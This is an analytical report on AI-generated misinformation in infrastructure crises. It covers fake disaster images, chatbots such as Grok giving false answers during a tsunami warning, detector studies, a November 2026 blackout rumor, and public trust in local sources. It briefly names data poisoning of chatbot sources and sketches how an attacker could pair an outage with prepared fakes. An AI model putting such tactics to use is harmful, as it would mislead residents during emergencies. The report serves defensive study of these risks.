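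Accounts differ on whether the picture fooled anyone at Network Rail. Briefly's *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax* reports that officials accepted it as genuine. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister Lord Hendy told parliament that they had treated it like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. In such cases staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to look, while checking drivers' reports, cameras and sensors on the structure. The minister had an interest in making the railway look competent, but trains stopped in both accounts. The law firm CMS notes in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that nobody has verified where the picture came from and that AI is only suspected. Someone could also have made it with ordinary photo software.

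The picture made it harder for a responder to decide whether a threat was real. Network Rail was right to stop trains, because 90 minutes of delays did far less harm than a train on a broken bridge would have. But anyone with a plausible picture can exploit that caution. If hoaxers did this every week, the railway would have to either stop trains every time or start ignoring reports, one of which might be true.

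A rail company can check a report of bridge damage by looking at the bridge. A water utility under attack may be worse off, because intruders can disable the alarms and readings that staff would normally use to dismiss a false report. Intruders disabled alarms in some places during the US water attacks of July 2026. If someone posted an AI-generated picture of a leaking chlorine tank during such an attack, the utility might have to send a person to the tank before it could deny the story.

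Many people make fake disaster pictures without intending sabotage. In 2025 the British Columbia Wildfire Service warned residents about viral AI-made pictures of wildfires. Comments under the pictures suggested that some viewers thought they were real, according to York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*. In October 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact debunked an AI video that appeared to show Hurricane Melissa from above. A fake view of a storm from space probably changes few decisions, but a fake picture of fire on a particular ridge could lead a family to take the wrong road.

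Labeling AI-generated content doesn't reliably prevent it from disrupting crisis communication. Chinese authorities detained a person who had published an invented video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labeled as AI-generated, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). A worried viewer who sees the label may still not know whether the bridge is standing, and people who copy the video may leave the label out.

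AI can also produce false evidence about who carried out an attack, sometimes when people are trying to help. After the US activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, the FBI released blurry images of a person it was seeking. Users sharpened them with AI tools, and many of the results changed the shape of the person's face and even the shirt. Stockwell warns that such pictures could lead people to target someone with no connection to the crime. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, internet users accused a missing student because he seemed to resemble someone in an FBI photograph. AI sharpening could make such a resemblance look much stronger, and people would be tempted to use it on a blurry camera image of someone near a pumping station.

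### Too many reports to check

Fake reports take staff time to check even when they fool nobody. Suppose a utility has two people answering reports from the public, and each report takes ten minutes to check. Twenty honest reports would take them an hour and 40 minutes. If 40 fake reports that look no different arrive at the same time, checking all 60 would take five hours. An honest report would then wait two and a half hours on average instead of 50 minutes, even if the staff caught every fake. Reporters at a small local newsroom face the same problem.

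The numbers are made up, and real offices do better by grouping reports about the same place. But the example shows why the volume of reports matters most at small utilities, and why it can do harm without changing what anyone believes. After the Lancaster picture, a Network Rail spokesperson complained to the BBC that such hoaxes add to the "high workload of our frontline teams". Nobody seems to have measured how many hours staff lose.

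People seeking advertising income or attention also add to the volume of content. The Independent reports about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. After a driver rammed a car into a crowd at Liverpool's football victory parade in 2025, 40% of the posts speculating that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, according to Stockwell. The accounts appeared to be seeking revenue. To residents, such posts can look like reports from many separate people.

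False posts can also mislead the software that some emergency agencies use to find signs of trouble on social media. *CrisisFake* (2026) illustrates this risk with Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Researchers built systems to find rescue requests in public posts and map them. A language model can write a plausible request from an invented family on a real street. If a system accepts the request and adds it to the map, a boat crew could go there while another family waits.

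Communities could use software to detect AI-written text, but short posts contain little evidence of who or what wrote them. A deeper difficulty is that genuine messages can also show signs of AI. The *CrisisFake* test data includes four versions of each message: the original human text, the same text lightly proofread by a model, a new text that a model wrote from verified facts, and a more emotional version of that new text. Someone trapped by a flood might ask a chatbot to correct her English before posting, and a filter that discarded everything with signs of AI would discard her message too.

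Video is no easier for a tired duty officer to judge. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) open *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, a test of detection software, with real and AI-generated clips from four crisis scenarios side by side, and challenge readers to pick out the fakes before looking at the answers.

The Turing Institute's researchers want government to agree in advance on what to monitor and how severe a false story must be before anyone escalates it. A small utility could fit such a plan on one page. It might decide, for example, to send staff out for every report of a chemical smell but never for theories about who is behind the attack.

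### Genuine notices dismissed as fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone can call a true story fake and be believed, or at least benefit from the doubt. In a crisis, this doubt would make it harder to tell whether a warning is real, and residents who have learned to be careful might ignore a real one.

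Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving four politicians. Most read a report, and 3,467 took part in versions that used video. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. Some of these responses appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others tried to rally supporters by blaming political opponents for the story.

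When the scandal was reported in text, both kinds of response raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a plain denial. They mostly failed when the scandal was on video, though the response that blamed opponents worked in one study. Neither response reduced trust in the media, and the evidence was mixed on whether they reduced belief in the scandal.

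The experiments show that falsely calling a story fake can protect a politician's reputation, but they are weak evidence that the same tactic could stop people from boiling their water. Most emergency notices are text, the format in which the tactic worked, but readers have different motives in the two cases. A politician's supporters want a reason to keep supporting him, and the experiments suggest that many will accept one without being sure that the story is false. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to dismiss a boil-water notice. The finding on video may also be out of date, because the study appeared in February 2024 and convincing AI video has become much easier to make since.

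In the documented cases, genuine official videos were called fake. Schiff and colleagues recount that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup. In Britain, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrongly called a Metropolitan Police video of a protest fake, and the claim got two million views. The police had to defend a real recording because of a chatbot's mistake, without anyone having to lie. Neither case involved a safety notice, and it is hard to find a case of residents ignoring a real water or evacuation notice because they thought it was AI-generated.

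Poor picture quality might also make people distrust real videos. Across three studies, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that distortions can make a video less credible, as can the visual flaws typical of deepfakes. A utility manager who films an update by flashlight and sends it over a failing network will produce a dark, broken-up video, which viewers could mistake for an AI-generated one.

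Agencies may hesitate to teach people to spot fakes because the training could make them doubt everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested several kinds of training on AI-made and real images, and participants got better at recognizing the fakes without getting worse at recognizing the real ones. The experiment did not test text alerts, and the participants were not in the middle of an emergency.

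### Chatbots with stale or wrong answers

A resident who asks a chatbot whether a warning is real is milling, which means seeking confirmation before acting, and this is sensible. A wrong answer defeats the purpose of checking. It can be worse than a neighbor's rumor because it arrives immediately and sounds like a summary of official sources.

An AI chatbot gave out false safety information during a real tsunami warning in 2025. On July 29, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. That evening, the chatbot Grok told users that Hawaii was safe and that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. because there were no significant waves in the data. The warning actually stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*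 (2025), a reprint of a San Francisco news report, also reports that Grok gave another user the correct answer four minutes after the false one, so neighbors could have received conflicting answers from the same source.

Luckily, the waves that reached Hawaii later that evening did no major damage, which limited the harm from the mistake. Users reported similar errors in the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results, though at least one critic had deliberately triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that its search updates quickly as new information appears.

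Stockwell explains that chatbots struggle with events too recent to be in their training data because they depend on what they can find on the web. In the first hours, that may be viral posts, some of them AI-generated, which a chatbot may repeat confidently instead of responding that it lacks reliable information. During the conflict between India and Pakistan, Grok identified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, analyzed about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of the Israel-Iran war. Stockwell reports that Grok also called AI-made videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities genuine while civilians were trying to find out where was safe.

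These errors date from 2025, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. Better models would fix some of them, such as the misidentified airport, but they can't supply a fact that nobody has published. On the first day of the Minnesota water attacks, the best possible answer about most towns' water would have been that the utility hadn't said. Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs also depend on published information. One called DebunkBot reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by 20% in a test with 2,000 believers, but it drew on a large body of knowledge about those theories, which wouldn't exist for an outage that began two hours ago.

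An attacker could also plant false pages for chatbots to find. Horton lists data poisoning, which corrupts the sources AI models learn from, among the tactics that the Turing Institute's researchers found in use. The researchers recommend that chatbots display a prominent warning when someone asks about an unfolding event.

Officials also use chatbots, and any errors they publish appear as official information. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted people to take the risk to his county seriously, so he asked a chatbot for a graphic of where dangerous winds might hit. He published it, but Laura Myers of the University of Alabama said it was "not meteorologically accurate". Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts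 think its use is already widespread in state and local disaster departments.

### False content made for one town

People who hear about a danger ask whether it applies to them, and this normally protects them from most of what circulates online. A family in a small town has little reason to act on a story about poisoned water somewhere in the Midwest, but a story that names their reservoir and shows their main street will seem to apply to them.

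Fake weather warnings already disrupt crisis communication. *Prebunk* (2026), published in September by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a stream of Facebook posts, each warning of a severe storm in one US state. Each post has an AI-made radar map showing the state's main cities, and hashtags based on the state's name or nickname. The wording is the same except for the place names. One post showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, which is hundreds of miles from the sea, and another warned of a "Texas Express". The posts are designed to go viral, and they always look urgent because they leave out when the storm will arrive.

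A careful reader could not rely on the missing time to identify a fake, because genuine alerts are often incomplete too, and a forger who had read the research on warnings could add a time.

According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, recognizable local details, legible signs and the familiar layout of a social media platform can make a false emergency picture more credible. The Lancaster picture is a better example of this than the weather posts because it showed a bridge that local people knew and appeared hours after an earthquake they had felt.

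False information may face no official competition in some languages. A city that issues notices only in English leaves its Somali speakers to rely on whatever Somali text reaches them, and a model can write a false notice in Somali as easily as the city could translate a true one. The AI "news" sites appear in 16 languages, which shows how easily such publishing spreads, but they aren't evidence that anyone has targeted a language group during an outage. Documented cases of that are hard to find.

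Stories can also be tailored to what a group already fears. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, some accounts claimed that the US government would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid. Bittle (2026) writes in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that this raised traumatic memories of colonization in a community with deep Indigenous ties. Anyone who believed the claim had a reason to refuse aid. Bittle doesn't attribute the claim to AI, and a person who knew Hawaii's history could have written it, but a language model makes that kind of knowledge available to someone who has never been there.

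### Pairing an outage with false content

Someone who causes an outage, unlike an ordinary hoaxer, knows in advance when it will start and what it will look like. They can have false content ready for the first hour, when residents most want an explanation and the utility is still finding out what failed. They could make the false claims more believable by including true details that only the intruder knows. They could also use the content to hide the cause or send repair crews to the wrong place.

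If the French account is right, the refrigerator attacks fit part of this pattern, because the sabotage came with false claims about who was behind it. The full pattern is still hypothetical. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes workshops, held by the think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's security center, in which experts wrote hypothetical crises to test how people would stay informed.

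A large blackout limits the reach of false posts because it takes much of the audience offline. Suppose that a post with a fake video reaches one in five people who are online, and that one in ten of those act on it. If a town of 10,000 loses its water but keeps its power, perhaps 8,000 residents are online, so 1,600 see the post and 160 act on it. If the town also loses power and only 500 phones still have a signal by evening, 100 people see it and 10 act on it. Those 100 may tell their neighbors, but the neighbors would hear the story without seeing the video that made it convincing.

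By this reasoning, an attack on water gives liars a better opportunity than an attack on power. The Minnesota attacks left phones, televisions and home internet working, and officials had published almost nothing. Rolling or partial power cuts offer the next best opportunity. In Atmos' *The Hurricane Conspiracies Made It Clear—We're Going Climate Delulu*, a survivor of Hurricane Helene in 2024 said that viral misinformation had filled what little internet bandwidth they had, in place of information from aid groups and government agencies. When a page takes five minutes to load, a household that loads a false one loses much of its chance to learn anything that hour.

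False stories circulating outside a blackout area can also cause harm. Residents who left the Berlin blackout area to read the news could have brought a false story home to people who couldn't check it. Relatives further away stay online and see rumors about the area, but they can't reach the person they are worried about, and some will call the emergency services.

The risk rises again when the power comes back. Phones reconnect within a few hours of each other, and people who have heard little all day catch up on everything posted in the meantime. The most shared posts may be false, and an outdated instruction can look as new as the current one. If an agency stops its updates once service returns, people have to sort through these posts without its help. Repairs also continue after the lights are on, so a false all-clear for the water could do more damage at this stage than during the blackout.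 In November 2026, emergency officials in Fannin County, Georgia, warned that AI-generated misinformation was complicating the recovery from a catastrophic flood (The Atlanta Focal, *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery*, 2026).

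## How much harm has AI-generated content done in real crises?

Most of the harms described so far are ones that AI-generated content could cause. One week in the United States in November 2026 gives some idea of its actual effects. Several large computer systems failed, a false story about a coming blackout spread, and anyone who wanted to add a convincing fake could make one.

Microsoft's email and other services failed on November 12 and were not fully back until November 14. On November 13 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all US departures for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. Several big banks had trouble on Monday, November 16, and Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network went down on Tuesday. The government had scheduled a test of its emergency alert system for that Tuesday. Posts on TikTok combined these events into a story that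 a 90-day nationwide blackout would begin on November 17.

### What the blackout rumor was made of

The date and the 90-day figure in the rumor both came from real documents. In *Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked*, a story for a neighborhood news site in Durham, North Carolina, Platt (2026) traced the date to a September 16 public notice about the alert test. The 90 days came from an October Fox News report on a Pentagon program called FORTRESS America. According to documents Fox reviewed, military bases were to be able to keep essential operations going for at least 90 days without outside support. The Pentagon's public memo doesn't include the figure or give a date for a civilian outage.

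The failures then made the prediction seem to be coming true. A Spanish-language TikTok post claimed the blackout had already started and cited the Microsoft and FAA outages as proof, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Other people shared a clip from a 2023 episode of *The Simpsons* in which the town loses power.

On November 14, a TikTok account posted an altered video of President Trump appearing to announce the blackout from the White House press room. Briceño (2026), in the PolitiFact fact-check *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, found the original footage from November 9, in which he made no such announcement. The account was using the clip to get people to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout. Snopes found another clip with the same sales pitch on Facebook and Instagram. Its maker had changed Trump's voice and mouth movements in video of his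 November 2 remarks, a routine task for AI tools.

Another fake did not require AI, since anyone with an image editor could have made it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked an invented post, attributed to Trump's Truth Social account, that urged people to stock up on 90 days of food and water.

| Part of the story | Where it came from | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | Public notice of a routine alert test | None |
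| 90 days | News report on a plan for military bases | None |
| The outages | Upgrades, updates and a software bug, according to the organizations affected | Indirect, in some cases |
| Clips of Trump announcing it | Real footage with altered speech | Very probable |
| Truth Social post | Invented | None needed |
| *The Simpsons* | Genuine episode from 2023 | None |

Real events and their timing seem to account for most of the story. It would still have had its date, its number and a week of alarming news if nobody had altered any clips, but without the outages there would have been little left except a routine test and some people selling cryptocurrency. This judgment is based on what the story contained, not on how many people each part reached. One of the clips circulated widely, but there seems to be no public count of how many people saw the clips compared with the ordinary posts.

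### AI's part in the outages

AI may have contributed more to the outages than to the rumor about them. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies have to install far more emergency fixes, and some of these fixes break things. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same pattern in the bank and NSA outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and NSA sources had told Congress the same thing.

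The push to fix vulnerabilities, which US officials blame for recent tech outages, doesn't explain everything. The FAA's trouble began when work to replace copper wire with fiber-optic cable in Arkansas flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Chase blamed a "software bug", and Apple blamed an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

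If the official account is right, none of these failures was an AI-enabled attack. But posts blaming AI for the outages weren't entirely wrong, which probably made the rumor harder to refute. To be accurate, officials had to deny a cyberattack while conceding that fear of future cyberattacks had helped cause the outages.

### What officials said

On Monday, the day before the test, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) answered the rumor on Facebook, saying that it loved "a good fan theory as much as anyone" but that there was no secret emergency. James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*, reports that the test would interrupt television and radio for about a minute, that phones would not receive it, and that nobody had to do anything. FEMA's reply addressed the claim about the test well, but it couldn't explain the outages that had made the claim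 interesting.

Other officials had less information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, which was a fair statement but left room for doubt. Trump said such things happen to the big and powerful. Politicians in both parties asked for briefings, and the activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries without offering evidence (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*).

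Advice on supplies was mixed. Mullin told Fox News that Americans had no need to stockpile. Vice President JD Vance said no to bunkers and to stocking up, then added that "you have to be prepared for everything". Britain's "Be Ready" campaign, launched on October 22, asked every household to keep three days of food and water. An American who had heard all three could reasonably have bought a few cases of water without believing what was said about November 17.

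### What people bought

People did buy more, but the evidence that the rumor caused it is weak. *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 21 of the 26 more expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out by the night of Sunday, November 15. David Bellinger, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, attributed the buying to the outages and apocalyptic talk on social media. Walmart also said its customers were stocking up on propane, bottled water and camping gear (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*).

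The timing doesn't fit the rumor well. Costco's finance chief said that sales of rice, canned goods, water and batteries had strengthened toward the end of October, more than two weeks before the Microsoft outage and even longer before the TikTok clip of Trump. The British campaign and the reports about the Pentagon's plan came out at about that time. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Survival Frog, a retailer of emergency food and radios, said its sales between October 27 and November 16 were up 450% on the weeks before. Its owner credited the British and European advice and the Pentagon plan. His figure covers weeks both before and after the outages, so it can't show whether the outages or the rumor increased sales.

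The increase may also have been modest at the big chains. Costco's US sales, excluding fuel and new stores, rose 8.1% in the four weeks to November 1, the same pace as over the first nine weeks of its financial year. Mizuho estimated that growth then reached 11% to 12%, and holiday shopping may account for some of that. For comparison, on March 12, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US toilet paper sales were 734% higher than on the same day a year earlier.

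Most of this buying did little harm. A family that stored three days of water is better prepared for a real outage, though someone who needed a generator for medical equipment that week might have had trouble finding one. People who bought cryptocurrency because of the altered clips were most clearly at risk of harm, but documented losses are hard to find.

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, warned against reading the viral posts as a shift in what Americans believe. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, quotes him as saying that the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine". He said big events set off theories that draw attention and then fade until the next event. People can view or share a post out of belief, worry, amusement or contempt, and many probably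 watched a *Simpsons* clip because it amused them. Purchases are better evidence of worry because they cost money, but they aren't evidence of belief in this particular story either. Measuring that belief would have required asking people in the week of November 17 whether they expected a blackout.

### Are the fears overblown?

The November episode is consistent with a 2023 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, *Misinformation reloaded?*. In it, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study news and how people evaluate information, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, and they disputed three of those fears.

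The first concern was that AI would increase the quantity of false content. Simon and his colleagues replied that false content was already plentiful, and that a small minority who seek it out consume most of it while everyone else sees little. If demand sets the limit, producing more will mostly add content that nobody reads. False posts also need distribution, and even a perfect fake reaches few people when an unknown account posts it.

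On quality, they pointed out that people could already make realistic fakes with photo software, but those who spread falsehoods mostly didn't bother because a real picture with a false caption works well enough. On personalization, they replied that the sender also needs data about readers and a way to reach them, which are harder to get than a message written for each reader. They also found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than general ones. They expected modest effects at best.

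After the many elections of 2024, Simon and Altay reaffirmed their view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had reached a similar conclusion. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections and judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

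Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2025) analyzed 91,452 misleading posts that users of the social network X had flagged through its community notes system. The AI-generated posts were more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and less harmful, than the rest. They also came from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral, which suggests that an unknown account can find an audience.

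One reply to the skeptics is that newer models write, speak and produce video far better and more cheaply than those described in the 2023 article, but better tools don't automatically mean more influence. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site linked to Russia that began using a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as before. The extra articles could increase the site's influence only if people read them.

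A better reply is that targeting false messages at a local area takes little effort. Most of the research on tailored messages concerns politics, where the sender is trying to change an opinion the reader already holds. A false notice about a named reservoir only has to make a claim to readers who don't know the facts. It doesn't need personal data either, because naming the town is enough to tailor it, much as naming the state is in the fake storm warnings on Facebook.

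The reply most relevant to infrastructure attacks concerns crises with little verified news. In an ordinary week, most people have no interest in false stories about their water, and any they see compete with plenty of accurate news. When the taps run dry, everyone in town wants to know why, including people who normally never visit dubious websites.

Suppose 1,000 posts about a town's water circulate on an ordinary day, 10 of them false. Adding 40 fakes raises the false share from 1% to about 5%. In the first hour of an outage there might be only 20 posts, 5 of them false, and the same 40 fakes would raise the false share from 25% to 75%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that each post is about equally likely to be seen. A skeptic would dispute that assumption because platforms favor accounts that already have followers. Still, the example shows why someone could accept the 2023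 argument for ordinary times but doubt it for the hours after an attack.

The November 2026 failures don't settle this. The banks and airlines failed in a country where phones, television and home internet worked, and reporters and fact-checkers were covering the story within days. For a national rumor in those conditions, the evidence favors Simon and his colleagues. For a town in its first hours without water, I find the reply more convincing, but it still rests mostly on argument. The Lancaster bridge picture and Grok's wrong answers about the tsunami warning are the best documented cases of false content interfering in the first hours of a crisis, and they did little damage.

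### Can people spot AI-generated content?

People mostly can't tell AI-generated content from real content, at least from the content alone. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers that tested this, with about 86,000 participants in total. Participants were right 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error included 50%. Average accuracy ranged from 52% for text to 62% for audio.

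People seem to find it especially hard to tell real pictures of places from AI-generated ones. In an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers (2025), about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgments and got 62% right. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Fake disaster pictures usually show landscapes, such as a burning hillside, a bridge or a flooded street.

Cloned voices also fool many listeners. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people real voices and AI clones of them. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognized a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Residents therefore can't reliably verify a voice message from the mayor by recognizing the mayor's voice.

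When most pictures are real, a person with 62% accuracy can reject more real pictures than fake ones. Suppose a resident sees 100 pictures during a flood, of which 10 are fake, and she judges both real and fake pictures correctly 62% of the time. She will reject about 6 of the fakes and about 34 of the 90 real pictures. If she ignores every picture she thinks is fake, more than four out of five of those she ignores will be real.

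These studies probably overstate how well people can spot fakes now, because the generators have improved since. The participants had also been told to look for fakes, and people scrolling through a feed during an emergency usually haven't. But residents can check a claim in ways that a quiz doesn't allow. Someone who doesn't notice that a picture of a collapsed bridge is AI-generated can still find out within minutes that the bridge is standing, by looking out of the window or ringing a friend who lives near it.

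### Can software spot it?

The September 2026 study *CrisisFake* suggests that software does no better on short disaster posts. It tested a detector made for social media, two that look for statistical traces of machine writing, and several language models that were simply asked whether a text was AI-written. The 12,000 texts were based on real posts from nine disasters, half human-written and half AI-written.

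They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 14 set-ups, the scores ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. The researchers also used posts from 42 other disasters to choose settings at which the detectors would rarely flag human writing. At such a setting, the best detector caught 3.6% of the AI-written texts, so it would have missed about 96 of 100 fake rescue requests.

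Training one detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but it had mostly learned that AI posts looked tidier. A crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links, punctuation and length, scored 0.784 at telling the original human posts from the plain AI versions. When the researchers evened out those features, the trained detector's score on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. A forger could remove the tidiness cue by asking the model for a few typos and a hashtag.

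The AI texts came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was far behind the best models even in 2025. The researchers had adapted it to write in the style of disaster posts, which makes detection harder, but stronger models can also write in that style. I therefore think the results are closer to the best case for detection than the worst.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would be of limited use to emergency managers, because a person can post a false rumor and a model can restate an official warning correctly. The researchers conclude that trust should rest on corroborated claims and accountable sources, and that platforms should do more of the policing.

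### How harmful were 112 real cases?

The October 2026 study *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* comes closest to measuring harm, although it measures only potential harm. Researchers from the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 of the charity's fact-checks, published between January 2025 and March 2026, of content in which AI might have played a part. The content had drawn tens of millions of views in Britain. For each item, the researchers asked whether it was seriously misleading, whether the subject mattered, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motive to act on it.

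They judged 94 of the items (84%) to be substantively misleading, but only 46 (41%) to have a real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm. The most common reason the other 66 lacked that potential was that too few people believed the claim (24 items), which agrees with what Simon and his colleagues would predict and with Uscinski's warning. Another 19 were about trivial subjects, 17 were only narrowly wrong, and in the remaining six the believers had no way or no reason to act.

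Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so the harmful share of all AI-generated content is probably well below the 41% in this sample. But a national charity is unlikely to see a false notice in one town's Facebook group or a voice message passed among neighbors, and these local cases matter most in an outage. Some of the content may also not have been made with AI. Fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI use in 33 cases and nearly so in 13. In the other 66, they considered it only likely or possible, or didn't assess it.

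About 63% of the items were about politics. The researchers sorted the possible harms into eight fields, including riots, fraud, damage to health and loss of trust in the police. Interference with emergency response is not among them. That may be because it rarely happened in Britain in those 15 months, or because the sample couldn't capture it.

### What nobody has measured

None of this research is based on observing people during an outage. The quizzes and detector tests measure how well AI-generated content is recognized, but someone can mistake an AI-generated post for human work and still not believe it. The UK researchers estimated what people might do if they believed such content. The retailers' figures record behavior, but nobody knows what the buyers had seen or believed.

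Few studies have examined misinformation in disasters, with or without AI. Hilberts, Govers and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Misinformation on Social Media*, searched for original research on false information in natural disasters. Of the 173 studies they started with, 9 qualified. They conclude that misinformation has led people to act inappropriately, overwhelmed emergency services and diverted resources. Those harms are plausible, but nine studies are limited evidence for them. The search also dates from April 2024, before most of the AI cases described here.

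The missing study could be simple. After an attack on a water system, researchers could use a telephone survey, like the one in Spain after the 2025 blackout, to ask residents which messages they saw and when, what they believed, and whether they boiled the water, left home or did nothing. They could then compare residents who had seen a particular fake with neighbors who hadn't.

The answers would have flaws, because people misremember, and those who see a lot of false posts differ from those who don't. The survey would also have to start within days of the attack, so someone would need to write the questions and get funding beforehand. Until someone does, the short list of documented harms is hard to interpret. It may be short because harm is rare or because cases go unrecorded. No existing dataset would include a resident who drank unboiled water because of a fake all-clear and had an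 upset stomach for two days.

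## Whom do people believe in a crisis, and does local trust help?

People can rarely tell from content alone whether AI generated it, so in an outage they have to rely on who is telling them. Emergency planners often respond by advising governments to speak through local people. For example, the Young Foundation's *Only a third of Brits think the government would support them* recommends sending national preparedness advice through trusted local networks. Surveys moderately support this idea, but some local sources have been badly wrong, and a few helped get people killed.

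### What the surveys find

The largest recent comparison is *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2025, the OECD asked people in 33 member countries to rate their trust in institutions from 0 to 10. The table gives the share who chose 6 or higher.

| Country | National government | Local government | Police | News media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
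| OECD average | 40% | 46% | 63% | 40% |
| France | 22% | 52% | 65% | 33% |
| Germany | 35% | 45% | 64% | 34% |
| Korea | 51% | 42% | 47% | 34% |
| Mexico | 53% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Spain | 43% | 48% | 62% | 37% |
| Sweden | 42% | 46% | 69% | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 39% | 52% | 37% |

On average, trust in local government is six points higher than trust in national government. In France the gap is 30 points, partly because trust in the national government fell from 34% to 22% in two years. People in Korea, Mexico, Norway and Iceland trust their national government more than local government. Trust in national governments can change quickly. In Britain it rose from 21.9% around the new year to 29.2% in March 2026, according to official figures in Research Live's *UK public more at home in local areas, ONS data shows*.

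The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government when asked the same question. Shin's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents to a Washington University in St. Louis survey had at least some trust in local government, compared with 32% for Congress. Urban and rural respondents rated local government nearly the same.

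Trust in federal information depends heavily on party. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans' mistrust rose under President Biden and fell after Trump returned, while Democrats' mistrust did the reverse. Federal officials explaining an attack on a water system would therefore face a skeptical audience, and who was skeptical would depend largely on the last election.

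Americans trust local news more than national news, and the parties differ less over it. In September 2026, 75% of Americans had at least some trust in information from local news organizations, 62% in national ones and 38% in social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). Democrats were 23 points more likely than Republicans to trust national news, but only 12 points more likely to trust local news. Other surveys give much lower figures. NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026) puts trust in local television news at 56% and in news overall at 25%, and Gallup (2026) found that only 14% had high confidence in television news. Pew counts people who have "some" trust, while Gallup counts only "a great deal" and "quite a lot", so the ranking of sources is more reliable than any single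 percentage.

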